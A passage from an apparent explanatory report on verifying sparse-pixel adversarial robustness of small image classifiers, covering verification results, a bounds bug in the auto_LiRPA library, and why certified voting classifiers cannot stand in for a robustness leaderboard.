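| bcv2 (MNIST, convolutional) | 94 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 | 131 s |
| bcv7 (Fashion-MNIST, convolutional) | 86 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 | 602 s |

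At three pixels, robust accuracy is known exactly for all five networks. At six, it is known only to lie between lower and upper bounds, which are up to 46 percentage points apart. If two networks' ranges don't overlap, the one with the higher range is certain to be more robust on the tested images. On those images, afc4 is more robust than bcv2 at five pixels, but at six their ranges overlap, so it isn't known which is more robust.

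For bcv2 at five pixels, the proofs cover all 67 images that nobody had broken. Some of the known adversarial examples may come from the verifiers, so σ-zero alone may not have found every error. Networks like this one would make a good test for sparse attacks, because we know which images can be broken.

Proofs for the largest network, which had about 35,000 neurons, took an average of 13 minutes with only three pixels allowed to change. Proofs for the one CIFAR-10 network were also tractable only at three pixels, or nine channel values. The network classified nine of ten images correctly, and four of those had known adversarial examples. Of the other five, FocusBranch proved three safe in just over two minutes each and a fourth in about 13 minutes, and it timed out on the last.

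Verification code can have bugs, just as attack code can. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, certified some images as robust even though they had known adversarial examples. The mathematics was sound, but the L0 code assumed that all inputs were between 0 and 1, and some of the networks took rescaled inputs. An adversarial example can be confirmed by running the model once, but there is no equally simple way to check a proof.

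### Why certificates can't supply the missing leaderboard

RobustBench excludes classifiers with random components, which rules out randomized ablation. Hammoudeh and Lowd's vote doesn't have to be random, but if each submodel casts a whole vote, a slight change to the input normally doesn't change the count, so the gradient is zero. RobustBench also excludes classifiers with zero gradients.

Voting also greatly increases the computation needed for a thorough attack. Each prediction by Levine and Feizi's classifier takes 10,000 runs of the network, so a Sparse-RS attack with 10,000 queries would take 100 million runs for one image. They attacked only 275 images for this reason.

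A separate leaderboard could admit voting classifiers and rank them by certified accuracy, but it would not help anyone choose an ordinary network. The certificate applies only to the vote, not to the underlying network when it classifies a whole image in a single run. A model such as sTRADES would have to learn to classify mostly hidden images before it could vote usefully, which would make it a different model. The ranking would also depend on how loose each proof is, so a classifier with a guarantee of 8 pixels could be more robust than one with a guarantee of 10.

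Exact verification avoids these problems because it works on ordinary networks and, if it has time to finish, its answer doesn't depend on a loose bound. But it is hard to scale. To cover every choice of 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, the verifier would have to check at least 3 × 10¹⁴ sets of pixels, even if each set contained 200. It would also have to succeed on sets that large in a network far bigger than any in the table.
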